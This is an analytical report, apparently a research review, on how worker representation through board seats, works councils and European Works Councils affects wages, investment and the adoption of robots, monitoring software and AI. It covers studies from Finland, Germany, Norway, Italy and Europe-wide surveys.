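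These estimates are less precise than they look. Again, many firms crossed the threshold in one direction or the other, so the reform raised coverage in the middle group by only 21 to 32 percentage points more than in the comparison groups. Dividing by those figures, as the second method did for the 1991 law, shows that the reform could have raised productivity by as much as 12% to 14% in the firms it reached, which is about as large as the estimate for the 1991 law. The 2008 reform therefore offers no evidence that consultation in small firms raises output, but it also doesn't rule out an effect as large as that of a seat on the management team.

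### Germany: a third of the seats, more capital, the same pay

A 1994 change in German law makes it possible to test the effect of giving workers board seats with votes. A large German company has an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the executives and often has to approve major investments. Until August 1994, stock corporations of any size, with a few exemptions, had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A political compromise then abolished this requirement for new stock corporations with no more than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The requirement therefore still applies to a company of that size registered on 9 August 1994, but not to an otherwise identical one registered a day later.

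*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared companies registered in the two years before the reform with those registered in the two years after. As a check, it made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect. The compromise behind the reform was a surprise and took effect within weeks, so founders had little chance to time their registration, and there is no sign that they did. Among small listed companies, workers held 30% of board seats in those registered before the reform and 3% in those registered after it.

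Worker directors had almost no effect on pay. After accounting for differences in the workers they employed, companies with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more than those without, and the more precise comparisons rule out a premium above 4%. Wages also responded about as much to a company's productivity in both groups, which suggests that board seats gave workers no extra bargaining power over pay.

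The study is best known for its finding on investment. Under Grout's hold-up argument, owners who expect workers to claim part of the return should invest less. Jäger and colleagues instead found that fixed assets per worker were higher by 0.44 to 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or about 55% to 80%. The standard errors are around 0.25, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly zero to more than a doubling. This is good evidence against a large fall in investment, but the size of any increase is very uncertain.

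The claim has also become more modest. The 2019 version of *Labor in the Boardroom* stated without qualification that worker directors raise the capital stock and reduce outsourcing. The later abstract adds "if anything" to the claim that they raise capital formation, and the effect on outsourcing is closer to zero in the newer data. A non-technical summary accompanying the paper's 2021 listing still puts capital stocks 40% to 50% higher with worker directors.

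If the increase is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Worker directors may take a longer view than shareholders and press for investment that keeps existing plants competitive. Or managers may enjoy running a bigger business and find worker directors useful allies against shareholders who would prefer dividends. In either case, worker directors might speed up spending on AI. But we can't tell whether they would favour systems that assist staff over systems that replace them, because the data measure how much capital a company has, not what it is used for.

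The absence of hold-up is consistent with the absence of a wage effect. Owners have little reason to hold back investment if worker directors cannot capture the returns, and shareholders kept two thirds of the votes. This offers some reassurance to employers who worry that consulting workers about AI will deter investment, but it is not evidence of what happens when workers gain power over the returns, as they might with a veto.

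### Norway: better jobs, but not because of the seats

Norwegian employees can claim board representation in firms with at least 30 staff. These firms have a single board rather than the separate supervisory and management boards used in Germany, which should bring worker directors closer to day-to-day decisions.

In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) first followed people who changed jobs. Workers who moved from a firm without worker directors to one with them gained about 4% in pay compared with former colleagues who moved to another firm without them. Those who moved the other way lost about 3%. When a firm's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% in firms without worker directors and by 0.2% in firms with them.

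Firms with worker directors offer better pay and greater security because they are larger and more unionised, not because they have worker directors. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to compare firms on either side of the 30-employee threshold. Wages do not jump at the threshold, although the share of firms with worker directors does. Pay also did not change noticeably in the years after a firm first acquired a worker director.

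Blandhol and colleagues concentrated on pay and earnings risk, so their study does not help with the question of investment. For AI, it is mainly useful as a warning about how to interpret surveys. A survey will probably soon find that companies with worker directors use AI more considerately. The Norwegian data show how that could be true and still give legislators no reason to require worker directors.

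### Asking workers directly

Harju and colleagues contrast their Finnish results with experiments in which employers asked workers for their views directly, rather than through representatives. Achyuta Adhvaryu and colleagues ran theirs in the Indian garment industry, and Jing Cai and Shing-Yi Wang in Chinese car manufacturing. The employers used anonymous surveys, and in the Chinese case workers evaluated their managers. Job satisfaction rose and fewer workers quit. In Finland, quits hardly changed and workers' ratings of their jobs rose only slightly.

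One possible reason for the difference is that an anonymous survey reaches everyone, including people who would never raise a complaint with a representative. Another is that Finnish workers already had other ways to be heard. The companies in the experiments had also agreed to take part, and a manager who volunteers to hear complaints is more likely to act on them than one the law requires to listen.

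A company could copy this for AI at almost no cost by surveying call-centre staff anonymously each month about the software's mistakes. Their knowledge might well improve the system. The survey would do less for a worker who objects to the monitoring itself, because the company chooses the questions and can stop asking.

### Why the effects are small, and whether AI is different

*What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review by Jäger and colleagues, reports small effects but does not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability. It also compares countries before and after reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and finds no effect on the wider economy or on the quality of industrial relations. The review suggests that the effects are limited because the laws give workers little authority, workers already have an informal voice, and the laws may interact with unions and collective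 bargaining. These explanations have different implications for AI.

Workers' limited authority explains the results on wages well. Finnish representatives cannot deal with pay at all, and German worker directors are a minority on a body that does not set it. Limited authority explains less about jobs and output. Finnish representatives rate their influence on major decisions near the bottom of the European range, yet of the three countries, the gains were clearest in Finland. Authority seems to matter more when workers and employers want different things than when one side knows something the other does not.

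AI raises both kinds of issue. Representatives can point out that a scheduling program ignores school hours without any authority, provided that management is glad to know. But they need considerable authority to stop a manager from using individual scores in dismissals if the manager sees those scores as the reason for buying the software. On that reading, the problem of lacking authority applies to AI almost unchanged in monitoring and job cuts, but only partly in design. A seat also helps only with decisions that reach the meeting. A company-wide AI contract will usually come before the board or the management team, but a department's subscription to a transcription tool may not. In Eindhoven, AI spread this way without the works council seeing it.

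Finnish workers report more say over their own work than workers anywhere else in Europe. Managers there often consult staff even without formal representatives. In a survey that Harju and colleagues analysed, 64% of managers in firms without representatives said they consulted workers, compared with 80% in firms with them. A law that adds 16 percentage points to an already high rate of consultation is unlikely to change much.

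This explanation is the least likely to carry over to AI. Informal voice works best on matters that a supervisor and a team can settle between them, such as the order of tasks. With AI, the supplier may have already fixed the relevant settings, and the supervisor may not understand them either. GGI reports that many Dutch AI projects start without anyone informing the works council, which suggests that consultation over AI can be limited even in a country with strong habits of consultation. If so, a formal right could add more than it did in Finland in 1991. The same reasoning suggests larger effects in the United States, where workers have fewer rights, although hostile relations between managers and staff could just as easily make a seat useless. No study has yet measured either possibility for AI.

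Board seats might achieve little because unions and collective bargaining already give workers a say. In Finland, collective agreements covered about 95% of workers in 1990, and practically every workplace with more than 150 employees had a shop-floor representative. A worker on the management team would then have little to add on the subjects those agreements cover. Where an agreement doesn't cover AI, that worker should have more to add on it until unions negotiate terms for AI.

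The German evidence gives little support to the idea of duplication. Worker directors had no larger effect on pay in industries where few companies follow collective agreements. Companies with worker directors paid about 3% to 4% more in industries where works councils are common, while the estimates for other industries were slightly negative. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the pattern is only suggestive. It makes practical sense, though, because the same person often sits on both the board and the works council. A worker director who hears in March that the company plans to buy scoring software in June can do little alone on a board where shareholders hold two thirds of the votes. But the works council can start preparing its demands immediately, and in Germany it can also refuse its consent.

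## Workplace representation and technology purchases: Italy, Germany and a survey of 28 countries

The studies of worker directors in Finland, Germany and Norway had no data on firms' technology purchases. Economists who study workplace representation through works councils and union bodies do have such data. Most of it dates from 2015 to 2019 and concerns robots, data analytics and other digital tools, so drawing lessons for today's AI means extrapolating from older technology. Representatives' rights also differ between countries. German works councils have a veto over technology that can monitor staff, while representatives in many other countries have only a right to be informed and consulted.

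### More technology where workers have representatives

In 2019, managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees answered a survey on technology and staff representation. Belloc and colleagues used the answers to compare workplaces that had a union body, works council or similar official structure (about a quarter of the total) with workplaces that had none. Seven percent of workplaces used robots, and 45% used data analytics to improve production or services.

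Among workplaces in the same country and industry, those with representation were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots and 15 points more likely to use data analytics. Most of that gap reflects other differences, above all that workplaces with representation are larger. Once the economists also allowed for size, age, ownership, type of contract and market conditions, the gap fell to 1.4 points for robots and 3.8 points for analytics, both still statistically significant. But since the differences recorded in the survey explain three quarters or more of the original gap, unrecorded ones, such as the quality of management, could well explain the rest.

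How much influence a representative body has seems to matter more than whether one exists. Where managers said representatives had moderate or great influence on recent decisions about how work was organised, the workplace was 8.4 percentage points more likely to use data analytics than one with no representatives. Where they said representatives had little or no influence, the difference was 0.8 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar for influence on training and working hours, and similar but weaker for the use of robots. Representatives who help to reorganise work may make new tools more useful, or competent managers may both listen to staff and keep their technology up to date. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

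Belloc and colleagues found little sign of another possible explanation for the association, that representatives make labour expensive or hard to dismiss. The association did not depend on whether the workplace had recently had strikes. It appeared only where employers and unions set pay centrally, which is where local representatives have the least influence on wages. But for analytics, the association was about twice as large where representatives had real influence on layoffs (6.1 points) as where they had little (3.0 points), which does fit the explanation. The survey has no wage data, so these tests are indirect.

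### The Italian comparison at 15 employees

Belloc and colleagues studied Italy to get closer to cause and effect. Employers there with more than 15 employees must accept a workplace union body if staff ask for one. These bodies can bargain over working hours, workloads, training and the division of productivity gains, and employers must inform and consult them on matters such as dismissals and safety. The economists took about 2,400 firms that were within five employees of the threshold in 2015 and examined their technology purchases between 2015 and 2017. "Advanced digital tools" here means big data analytics, internet-connected devices, virtual reality or cybersecurity. The category is only a loose guide to how workers would respond to AI, because they have little reason to resist cybersecurity.

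Crossing the threshold made firms 9.3 percentage points more likely to have a representative body. Firms above it were 5.7 points more likely to have bought advanced digital tools, with a margin of error that puts the difference between about 2 and 9 points. They were no more likely to have bought robots, but so few small firms buy robots that a difference would have been hard to detect.

The table shows the main comparison and two checks. Figures are in percentage points, and the p-values in brackets are the probability of a gap at least that large if the threshold made no difference.

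| Outcome | Simple comparison | Without firms at the threshold | Allowing for a trend with size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has a representative body | 9.3 (<0.001) | 12.0 (<0.001) | 4.6 (<0.001) |
| Bought advanced digital tools | 5.7 (0.005) | 4.0 (0.055) | 1.0 (0.619) |
| Bought ordinary computing equipment | 2.8 (0.081) | 3.9 (0.024) | −1.8 (0.239) |
| Bought robots | 0.7 (0.466) | −0.1 (0.917) | 1.5 (0.061) |
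| Share of staff trained | 3.5 (0.044) | 2.7 (0.166) | 4.5 (0.013) |
| Changed its production process | 5.8 (0.002) | 4.9 (0.018) | 5.4 (0.005) |

The last column most weakens the headline result. A firm with 20 employees is more likely to buy digital tools than a firm with ten, regardless of the law, but the simple comparison attributes the whole difference to the threshold. When Belloc and colleagues allowed purchases to rise steadily with size, the effect on digital tools almost disappeared. They also tested a false threshold at ten employees, where no right begins, and still found positive effects, though generally much smaller ones, as one would expect if size itself matters. They prefer the simple comparison because a few unusual firms can distort a trend estimated over so narrow a range. This is a reasonable concern, but the 6-point rise remains possible but not established.

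The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Dividing the 5.7-point effect by the 9.3-point rise in coverage, as for the Finnish law, implies that having a representative body raised a firm's chance of buying digital tools by 61 percentage points. Only about a third of the firms below the threshold bought any. Belloc and colleagues' version of this calculation, which leaves out firms at the threshold, gives 32 points with a wide margin of error. Either the true effect is much smaller than the estimate, or something else changes at 15 employees.

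Workers in Italian firms above the threshold also have stronger protection against unfair dismissal, and their firms can use a subsidised short-time working scheme. Reforms in 2012 and 2014 narrowed the difference in dismissal protection but left many existing employees under the older rules. The results were similar when the economists excluded firms that had used the subsidy or had changed their hiring plans because of the 2014 reform, but they acknowledge that their estimates may combine the effects of representation and dismissal protection. Firms above the threshold also dismissed fewer people, by 0.7% of their workforce a year, and stronger dismissal protection would reduce dismissals even without representation.

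The change in production processes is the most robust finding because it holds up in both checks, while the increase in training holds up in one. If representation has an effect in these firms, the evidence is better for a change in how they work than in how much technology they buy. Employers who fear that representatives will block digital tools can take some reassurance from the estimates, since even the least favourable one shows no fall in those purchases. But a firm with 16 employees is a poor guide to what happens when a bank or a hospital buys AI, partly because the owner of such a small firm probably knows everyone by name.

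### Software that watches employees

Employers and workers may both welcome data analytics that improves a delivery route, but their interests conflict when it is used to score the driver, which makes this use a harder test of representation. In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2023) used the same European survey to study workplaces that use data analytics "to monitor employee performance".

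They begin with a model of why representatives might make an employer more willing to buy such software. A worker chooses how much effort, e, to make. Effort leads to success with probability a × e. If the worker fails, the employer notices with probability µ and dismisses the worker, who then gets an outside income w₀ instead of the wage w. Effort costs the worker de²/2, so a higher d means that the worker finds effort more unpleasant. The worker's best choice is

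e = aµ(w − w₀)/d.

Monitoring raises µ, because the employer sees more, and a, because better information helps managers organise and train. But it also raises d, because people who feel distrusted put less effort into the job. Representatives reduce the gains in µ and a by limiting what the employer may do with the data, and they reduce the rise in d by making the monitoring more acceptable. They also add the cost of negotiating.

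With invented numbers, representation can turn monitoring from a mistake into a good investment:

| Situation | a | µ | d | Effort per unit of w − w₀ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitoring | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Monitoring, no representatives | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| Monitoring, with representatives | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.53 |

In this example, an employer without representatives would gain nothing from the software, because workers' resentment more than cancels the benefit of closer monitoring. With representatives, effort rises by about a third, and the employer buys the software if that increase is worth more than the price plus the cost of negotiating. The result depends on how much workers resent being watched. If d rose only to 1.2 without representatives and 1.1 with them, effort would be 0.73 and 0.57 respectively, and representation would make the software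 less attractive. In the full model the employer also adjusts the wage, which makes the direction of the effect even less clear. Theory alone therefore cannot show whether representation leads to more monitoring or less.

In the survey, about 27% of workplaces used data analytics to monitor performance. Workplaces with employee representation were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so, after allowing for size and other differences. They were also about 3 points more likely to have expanded its use in the previous three years. The economists sometimes call these tools "AI-based", but the survey asked managers about data analytics in general, so a manager who compares sales per employee in a spreadsheet could reasonably have answered yes.

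Belloc and colleagues then applied a discontinuity design to many countries. The size at which workers can demand representation varies, from 10 employees in Czechia to 50 in France, so they measured how far each workplace was from its own country's threshold. Among workplaces within four employees of the threshold, those above it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have representatives and 4.6 points more likely to use analytics to monitor staff.

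Those two figures are difficult to reconcile. For representation to have caused the whole increase in monitoring, practically every workplace that gained representatives because of the threshold would also have had to take up monitoring because of it. The estimate also changes with the range of sizes compared. Within three employees of the threshold it is 3.3 points and no longer statistically significant, and it grows steadily to 7.1 points as the range widens to 15 employees either side. This growth would be expected if larger workplaces simply monitor more. Among single-site firms, which are the easiest to place above or below the threshold, the estimate is 3.8 points and again not significant.

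The economists found no significant effects at the false thresholds they tested, which gives their method some support. But these tests used smaller samples, and the estimate at a false threshold of 30 employees was 5.6 points, larger than the main result. The discontinuity is therefore weak evidence that representation increases monitoring, and somewhat better evidence that representation does not greatly reduce it, at least in workplaces of this size.

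### Does a veto make a difference to these results?

*Contested Transparency* does not report whether the association differs between countries where representatives must approve monitoring and countries where the employer need only consult them. That comparison would be a useful test. Belloc and colleagues name Austria, Germany and the Netherlands as countries that require approval. They mention in a footnote that the association looked similar when they kept only countries that give representatives special rights over monitoring, but they publish no figures and do not say that all of these countries require approval.

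The discontinuity estimate is even less informative about vetoes. German and Austrian workers can elect a works council once a workplace has five employees, but the survey covers only workplaces with at least ten, so the economists left both countries out. The Netherlands is the only country left in the estimate of the three they name as requiring approval.

The survey recorded whether a workplace had representatives, but not whether they had negotiated over the software or had any legal power to refuse it. A body that met twice a year and never discussed monitoring counts the same as one that spent six months bargaining over it. The paper concludes that restricting employers' discretion over monitoring does not seem to slow its adoption, but the evidence supports a narrower claim, that workplaces with representatives use monitoring software at least as often as similar workplaces without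 them.

That narrower claim leaves open whether workers gained anything. Representatives might have won a ban on individual scores or a promise that nobody will lose a job over the data, and the survey would record only that the workplace monitors its staff. There is one indirect hint that the terms of monitoring differ where workers have representatives. Belloc and colleagues looked at workplaces where more than 40% of staff solve unfamiliar problems, since such people may hide their experiments if they feel watched. In these workplaces, monitoring was associated with a higher chance of a new or improved process, by about 10 percentage points without representatives and 14 with them. In other workplaces, the difference was about 15 points without representatives and 11 with them. The economists call this part of their analysis exploratory, and with so many combinations to compare, some will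 differ by chance.

### Why a German study found less digital equipment

A study of Germany alone, *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018), reached a different conclusion. It used a 2016 survey of private-sector plants with at least five employees. Managers rated, from 1 to 10, how well their plant was equipped with digital and automation technology compared with others in the same sector.

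Only 11% of plants with works councils had not considered digital technology at all, compared with 27% of plants without one, but councils are common in large plants, which buy more technology. After allowing for size, sector, workforce and other characteristics, plants with a council rated their equipment lower, at 5.8 on average compared with 6.1. The 0.3-point gap remained when the economists gave more weight to the plants without councils that most resembled plants with them. Works councils made no reliable difference to how intensively plants had considered digital technology, which suggests that whatever holds the technology back happens after managers start thinking about it.

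Genz and colleagues expected an exception for physically demanding work, because a works council charged with protecting health should welcome machines that do the lifting. In plants where nobody did such work, the rating was 5.9 with a council and 6.3 without. Where everybody did, it was 5.7 with a council and 5.6 without. But only 46 plants in that comparison had a workforce doing entirely physically demanding work, and the exception was no longer statistically significant after reweighting. The evidence for an exception was stronger in how seriously plants had considered digital technology. So there is some evidence that councils encourage interest in tools that reduce physical strain, but not much that plants end up with more of them.

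Genz and colleagues suggest that delay explains the lower ratings. Most connected technology can record what individual employees do, so a German works council can usually insist on agreeing to it before it is introduced. Management may decide to buy a system and then need months to persuade the council. If so, plants with councils would be at an earlier stage in any given year's survey, even if they later caught up. The economists had answers from only one year, so they could not tell a slower start from a permanently lower level, and they draw no conclusion about cause.

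The German and European results may both be right, because they measure different things. The European survey recorded whether a workplace uses data analytics at all, while managers in the German survey rated their plant's equipment against the rest of its sector. If six out of ten plants with councils used analytics in one department each, and five out of ten plants without councils used it everywhere, the plants with councils would score higher in the European survey and lower in the German one. Managers' ratings may also reflect their mood. A manager who has just spent half a year negotiating over a scheduling system may well rate the plant's technology a little lower than an outsider would.

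National law could also explain the difference. Most of the European countries give representatives weaker rights over monitoring technology than Germany does. If consultation encourages adoption while a veto slows it, we would expect a positive average across Europe and a negative result in Germany. Neither paper tests this explanation, though it would be important for understanding what voice without a veto can achieve.

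Selection is perhaps the most likely explanation for the disagreement. Both papers compare workplaces at one point in time and start with a large raw gap in favour of those with representatives. Adjusting for size and other characteristics shrinks that gap in one paper and reverses it in the other. When adjustments can change the sign of a result, modest differences in what the economists adjusted for could explain why the papers disagree. In their equipment analysis, Genz and colleagues also excluded plants whose managers saw no use for digital technology.

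All of these effects are small. A gap of 0.3 on a ten-point scale and a difference of 4 percentage points in the use of analytics are both far less than would be expected if representatives decisively hindered or helped the adoption of new technology.

### Robots in German plants: same purchase, different consequences

A survey that covers only robots can't distinguish a factory that retrains its welders after installing a welding robot from one that dismisses them. The best evidence on such differences is in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025), which tracks individual workers in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018.

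Plants with and without works councils showed no clear difference in whether they took up robots, but the estimate is imprecise. Only 1.6% of plants in the comparison adopted robots for the first time. The share was 0.4 percentage points lower where there was a council, with a margin of error from 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. That range is compatible with councils preventing most first purchases or increasing them by a quarter. The result therefore provides no clear evidence that councils hinder robot adoption, but it does not prove that they have no effect.

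To study what happened to staff, Findeisen and colleagues matched each production worker in a plant that adopted robots with a similar worker in a plant that never did. The pairs had the same sex, type of contract, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay, experience and plant size. Their plants either both had a council or both lacked one. All had been in their plant for at least two years before the robots came, which excludes specialists hired to run them. This gave 17,721 workers in 718 plants. The economists then used difference-in-differences to measure how robots changed workers' prospects, separately for plants with and without councils, and compared the two effects.

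In plants with a works council, the arrival of robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely than their matched counterparts to still be with their employer. There was no such increase in plants without a council, where after three years workers were about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere, and those aged 55 and over about 3 points less likely. Younger workers who left generally found other jobs, so councils protected older workers most.

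Councils made the most difference where the employer could easily find replacements. In the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy, adopting robots clearly raised retention if there was a council. Elsewhere, plants with and without councils kept their workers at similar rates. An employer that struggles to recruit has reason to retrain its workers even without a council. If the same holds for AI, representation would matter more to call-centre agents in a town with high unemployment than to nurses whom the hospital cannot replace. The nurses can threaten to leave more credibly, but they also need less protection.

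Works councils had no measurable effect on how average wages changed after robots arrived. This is unsurprising because German works councils do not negotiate pay, but they can influence which pay grade an employee belongs to. Among workers in routine manual jobs who stayed with their employer, pay fell after robots arrived if the plant had no council and held steady if it had one, a difference of about 3.5%. Councils therefore seem to have prevented losses for the workers most exposed to automation, but not to have won other workers a share of the gains.

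These results rest on much better data than the European survey's, but they have two weaknesses. Workers decide whether to elect a council, so plants with councils may have managers who would have treated staff well without one. Matching workers within each kind of plant does not remove that difference. Findeisen and colleagues also treated each pair of workers as independent when calculating margins of error. Workers in the same plant share robots and a council, so the true margins are probably wider.

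### Which robots, and at whose expense

The plants with councils did not buy more robots per worker, but they appear to have bought different kinds. The share of large industrial robots that work behind a safety fence was about 17 percentage points higher than in similar plants without councils. The share of robots costing less than €50,000, many of which work alongside people, was about 9 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Findeisen and colleagues regard the fenced robots as higher in quality because they are generally more powerful and productive. They argue that a council makes it costly to displace workers, so managers pass over robots that would save a few wages but add little output, and buy only those that pay for themselves.

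Safety might be a simpler explanation for this preference, since a fence keeps a robot from hitting anyone and health and safety is one of a council's main responsibilities. If councils instead push employers towards more productive technology because dismissals are costly, they might also discourage AI such as a chatbot that replaces support staff but answers customers badly, whereas if they mainly care about physical safety, the result has little to do with software.

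Plants with councils also trained more of their staff around the time they adopted robots. The share of staff in training was about 5 percentage points higher than in plants without a council before adoption, 14.5 points higher around the time of adoption, and 7 points higher afterwards. Only the 14.5-point gap is clearly different from zero. Workers in simple jobs, who usually receive little training, shared fully in the increase. This fits what Freeman and Lazear predicted about job security and skills.

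The published claims about productivity go furthest beyond the evidence. ZEW's *Technologisation*, a plain-language summary from the research institute that published the study, quotes Schlenker as saying that the gains from robots are higher in plants with a works council. In the study, value added per worker was about 12% higher in these plants before adoption and about 30% higher afterwards. But the 12% estimate is so imprecise that the true gap could already have been 30% before adoption, so the gap may not have changed. Findeisen and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive, not causal. The comparisons are consistent with councils making automation more productive, and they don't support the fear that councils make it less productive.

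This job security may have left fewer jobs for people outside the plants. Around the time of adoption, plants with councils hired about seven fewer people in the first half of the year than similar plants without them, compared with an average of 14 hires across all adopters. Total employment was about the same, because employers filled the new jobs with retrained staff instead of outsiders. The hiring gap also existed before and after adoption, at about half the size, so the robots probably account for only part of it.

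Works councils answer to the employees who elect them, and job applicants have no vote. A 55-year-old welder who keeps a job may gain far more than a 25-year-old applicant loses by looking elsewhere, since the study found that younger workers moved fairly easily to new employers. That argument would be weaker if AI reduced entry-level jobs across many employers at once. Protecting current staff would then leave young people with fewer jobs to apply for, and researchers who studied only current staff would judge the outcome a success.

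Even if all these effects are real, they do not show what consultation can achieve without a veto, because German works councils can refuse monitoring technology and contest dismissals. An employer may retrain the welders in return for the council's agreement on something else.

### Evidence on AI itself

Studies have begun to measure the adoption of AI specifically, rather than robots or general analytics. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analysed surveys of firms in 15 EU countries and 24 industries between 2021 and 2025. They found less AI adoption where strict rules on hiring and firing apply to industries with high staff turnover, and more where firms had invested in digital training and good organisation. They did not set out to measure the influence of worker representation. Their data also describe whole industries, so they could not have compared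 firms with and without works councils.

Their result on dismissal rules nonetheless complicates repeating the Italian study with AI. If dismissal protection discourages AI while representation encourages it, and both begin at 15 employees, comparing firms on either side of that threshold would show only the net effect, which could be zero even if each effect was large.

The project closest to this question, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, runs from November 2025 to September 2028. According to the project, the influence of worker voice on AI inside firms "remains largely unstudied". Its researchers plan to combine administrative records on German firms with new surveys of employers to measure whether firms with works councils adopt AI, which kinds they adopt and how they use it.

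That design should help with a problem in the earlier surveys, which don't distinguish workplaces that use software to assist staff from those that use it to replace them. The study will still have to account for the many other ways in which plants with councils differ from plants without them. And because it covers Germany, where councils have a veto over much of the software in question, it can show how strong representation affects the use of AI, but not whether a right to be consulted would have been enough.

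## European Works Councils: opinions that multinationals need not follow

Unlike German works councils, European Works Councils (EWCs) have no veto, so their record is better evidence of what consultation alone can achieve. An EWC is made up of employee representatives from a multinational's sites in different countries, and central management must inform and consult it about decisions that affect more than one country. Nearly all the evidence on EWCs comes from surveys, most of which predate today's AI systems.

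### Which companies and which decisions

The EU created EWCs in 1994 after a dispute at the appliance maker Hoover, recounted in *Is there more than coffee for European Works Councils?* (De Spiegelaere and Jagodzinski, 2020). In January 1993, Hoover offered to keep a Scottish factory open if its workers accepted a pay freeze and a longer week. They agreed, and Hoover planned to close a French factory with about 700 workers. An EWC would have given the two workforces a way to contact each other, but it would not have stopped Hoover from setting them against each other. A company could do much the same today by telling two call centres that whichever accepts its AI software first will stay open.

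A company qualifies for a European Works Council (EWC) if it has at least 1,000 employees in the EU, including at least 150 in each of two member states. It must start negotiations only if at least 100 employees across two member states, or their representatives, ask for one. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2024), about 1,000 of the nearly 4,000 qualifying companies have an EWC or a similar body. Those that do are mostly the larger ones, so they employ more than half of the workers in all qualifying companies.

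An EWC deals only with transnational matters. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2450* (2025), which revises the rules, counts a measure in one country as transnational if its consequences are likely to affect the company's staff in another. Suppose a company installs AI in its Polish call centre so that it can take over calls from Portugal. Only Polish staff use the software, but Portuguese staff lose their work, so the EWC should have a say. It has no say over ordinary operational decisions, such as a French branch's purchase of its own transcription tool. EWCs, like Dutch works councils, will therefore miss many of the small purchases that bring AI into a company.

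Where an EWC does have a say, management must give it enough information, early enough, to assess the likely effects in depth. The representatives discuss the plan, sometimes with an expert, and meet management to give their opinion. Management then decides. It need not follow the opinion, or wait a month after rejecting it, as it must in the Netherlands. EWC members also cannot call a strike. But a German or Dutch member who hears of a monitoring system at an EWC meeting can warn a national works council that has a veto over it. Some of an EWC's influence may therefore be visible only in national negotiations.

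### What representatives reported in 2018

The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), the research centre of the European trade unions, ran the largest survey of EWC members and published it as De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński's *Can anybody hear us?* (2019). The institute knew of 1,115 EWCs and similar councils and had contact details for members of 505 of them. It wrote to 5,099 representatives, and 1,635 of them, from 365 councils, replied, according to De Spiegelaere and Jagodziński's presentation *EBR und SEBR Umfrage 2018* (2020). The response rate was 32%, with an average of four or five respondents per council. The researchers weighted the answers by country, industry and type of council, but could not correct for the possibility that more active or more frustrated members were more likely to reply.

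Members rated their meetings much higher for contact with each other than for influence on management. The figures below come from *Mehr Rechte nötig* (2022), an article in Böckler Impuls, the magazine of a German foundation with close ties to unions.

| Purpose of the meeting | Members who found meetings effective for it |
|---|---:|
| Contact with members from other countries | 86% |
| Information from management | 78% |
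| Agreeing a position among members | 77% |
| Consultation | 52% |
| Influencing decisions | 23% |

The same gap between being informed and being usefully consulted appears on individual subjects. Almost every member (98.2%) said management had raised the company's economic and financial situation, but only 38.5% said there had been useful consultation on it.

Timing explains part of the gap. Only about one in five members said management generally informed or consulted the EWC before making its final decision. Another 44% said this happened after the decision but before management carried it out, 19% said while management was carrying it out, and nearly 10% said afterwards.

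An opinion given after the final decision cannot easily affect whether a company introduces a system or which one it buys, but it can still affect the terms. The European Commission describes a case in which a multinational closed a plant because of the economic crisis in southern Europe. Its EWC was decisive in securing a plan that let about 50 employees keep their jobs by moving to plants in the company's home country. If a company has already signed a contract for a customer-service chatbot, its EWC might do best to argue for retraining and jobs elsewhere in the group.

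More than a third of European Works Council members had received no training for the role in the previous three years, although the law entitles them to it. This is a serious handicap when dealing with AI, because a representative may know from experience what a plant closure involves but is much less likely to know what to ask about a scoring model.

Members met more often than a survey had found about ten years earlier, and were more satisfied with how management informed and consulted them. Training and coordination with national representatives had not improved, and timing does not seem to have improved either. Jagodziński (2016), in *European Works Councils*, cited earlier survey results in which 24% of councils received information, and 20% could give their views, before decisions were final. The 2018 figures are no better, though the questions may have differed.

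### Which councils gain influence

In *When are European Works Councils informed and consulted*, De Spiegelaere (2021) used the 2018 answers to study why so few EWCs influence decisions. He compared the roles of management, of relations among the representatives and of relations between the two sides, while allowing for members' home countries, the company's industry and where it is headquartered.

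Management's behaviour mattered most. Members reported better information, consultation and influence when the managers they met had the power to decide, and when those managers looked for solutions both sides could accept. Regular contact among representatives between meetings and coordination with local representatives also helped, while hostile relations with management did harm. In the survey as a whole, 67% of members said the managers they met had real decision-making power, and one in five said the managers made no attempt to reach agreement.

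These associations probably overstate how much management's behaviour matters, because the same people rated both the managers and their own influence. A member who has just won a concession tends to remember the managers as cooperative. Companies may also send senior managers to meetings because they already welcome advice, in which case sending one to a reluctant company's EWC would change little. Still, the finding is plausible, because an EWC has few ways to make an unwilling employer listen.

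The use of confidentiality also suggests that willingness matters. *EWC Confidential* (Meylemans and De Spiegelaere, 2020) drew on ten interviews about four EWCs. Three of the EWCs received little information, received it late, and still had to keep it secret. The fourth received sensitive information early and faced no such restriction. Managers often say they consult late because of the risk of leaks, especially in listed companies, but if that were the main reason, EWCs that hear about plans early should face the strictest secrecy. Similarly, in the 2018 survey, members who thought that management withheld information were more likely to feel unable to discuss what they did receive. Some companies seem to use secrecy to keep the EWC weak, though a past leak could also make a company both slower to share information and stricter about secrecy.

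Contact with worker directors may help EWCs learn of plans sooner. According to the ETUI brief *Friends in high places* (2022), having an employee representative on the company's board does not by itself make an EWC more effective, but members who communicate with that representative report that their EWC works better. This doesn't prove that the contact helps, because well-organised members may simply be more likely to make it. But it suggests that a board seat is of little use to an EWC that has no contact with the representative.

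### Why employers give a happier account

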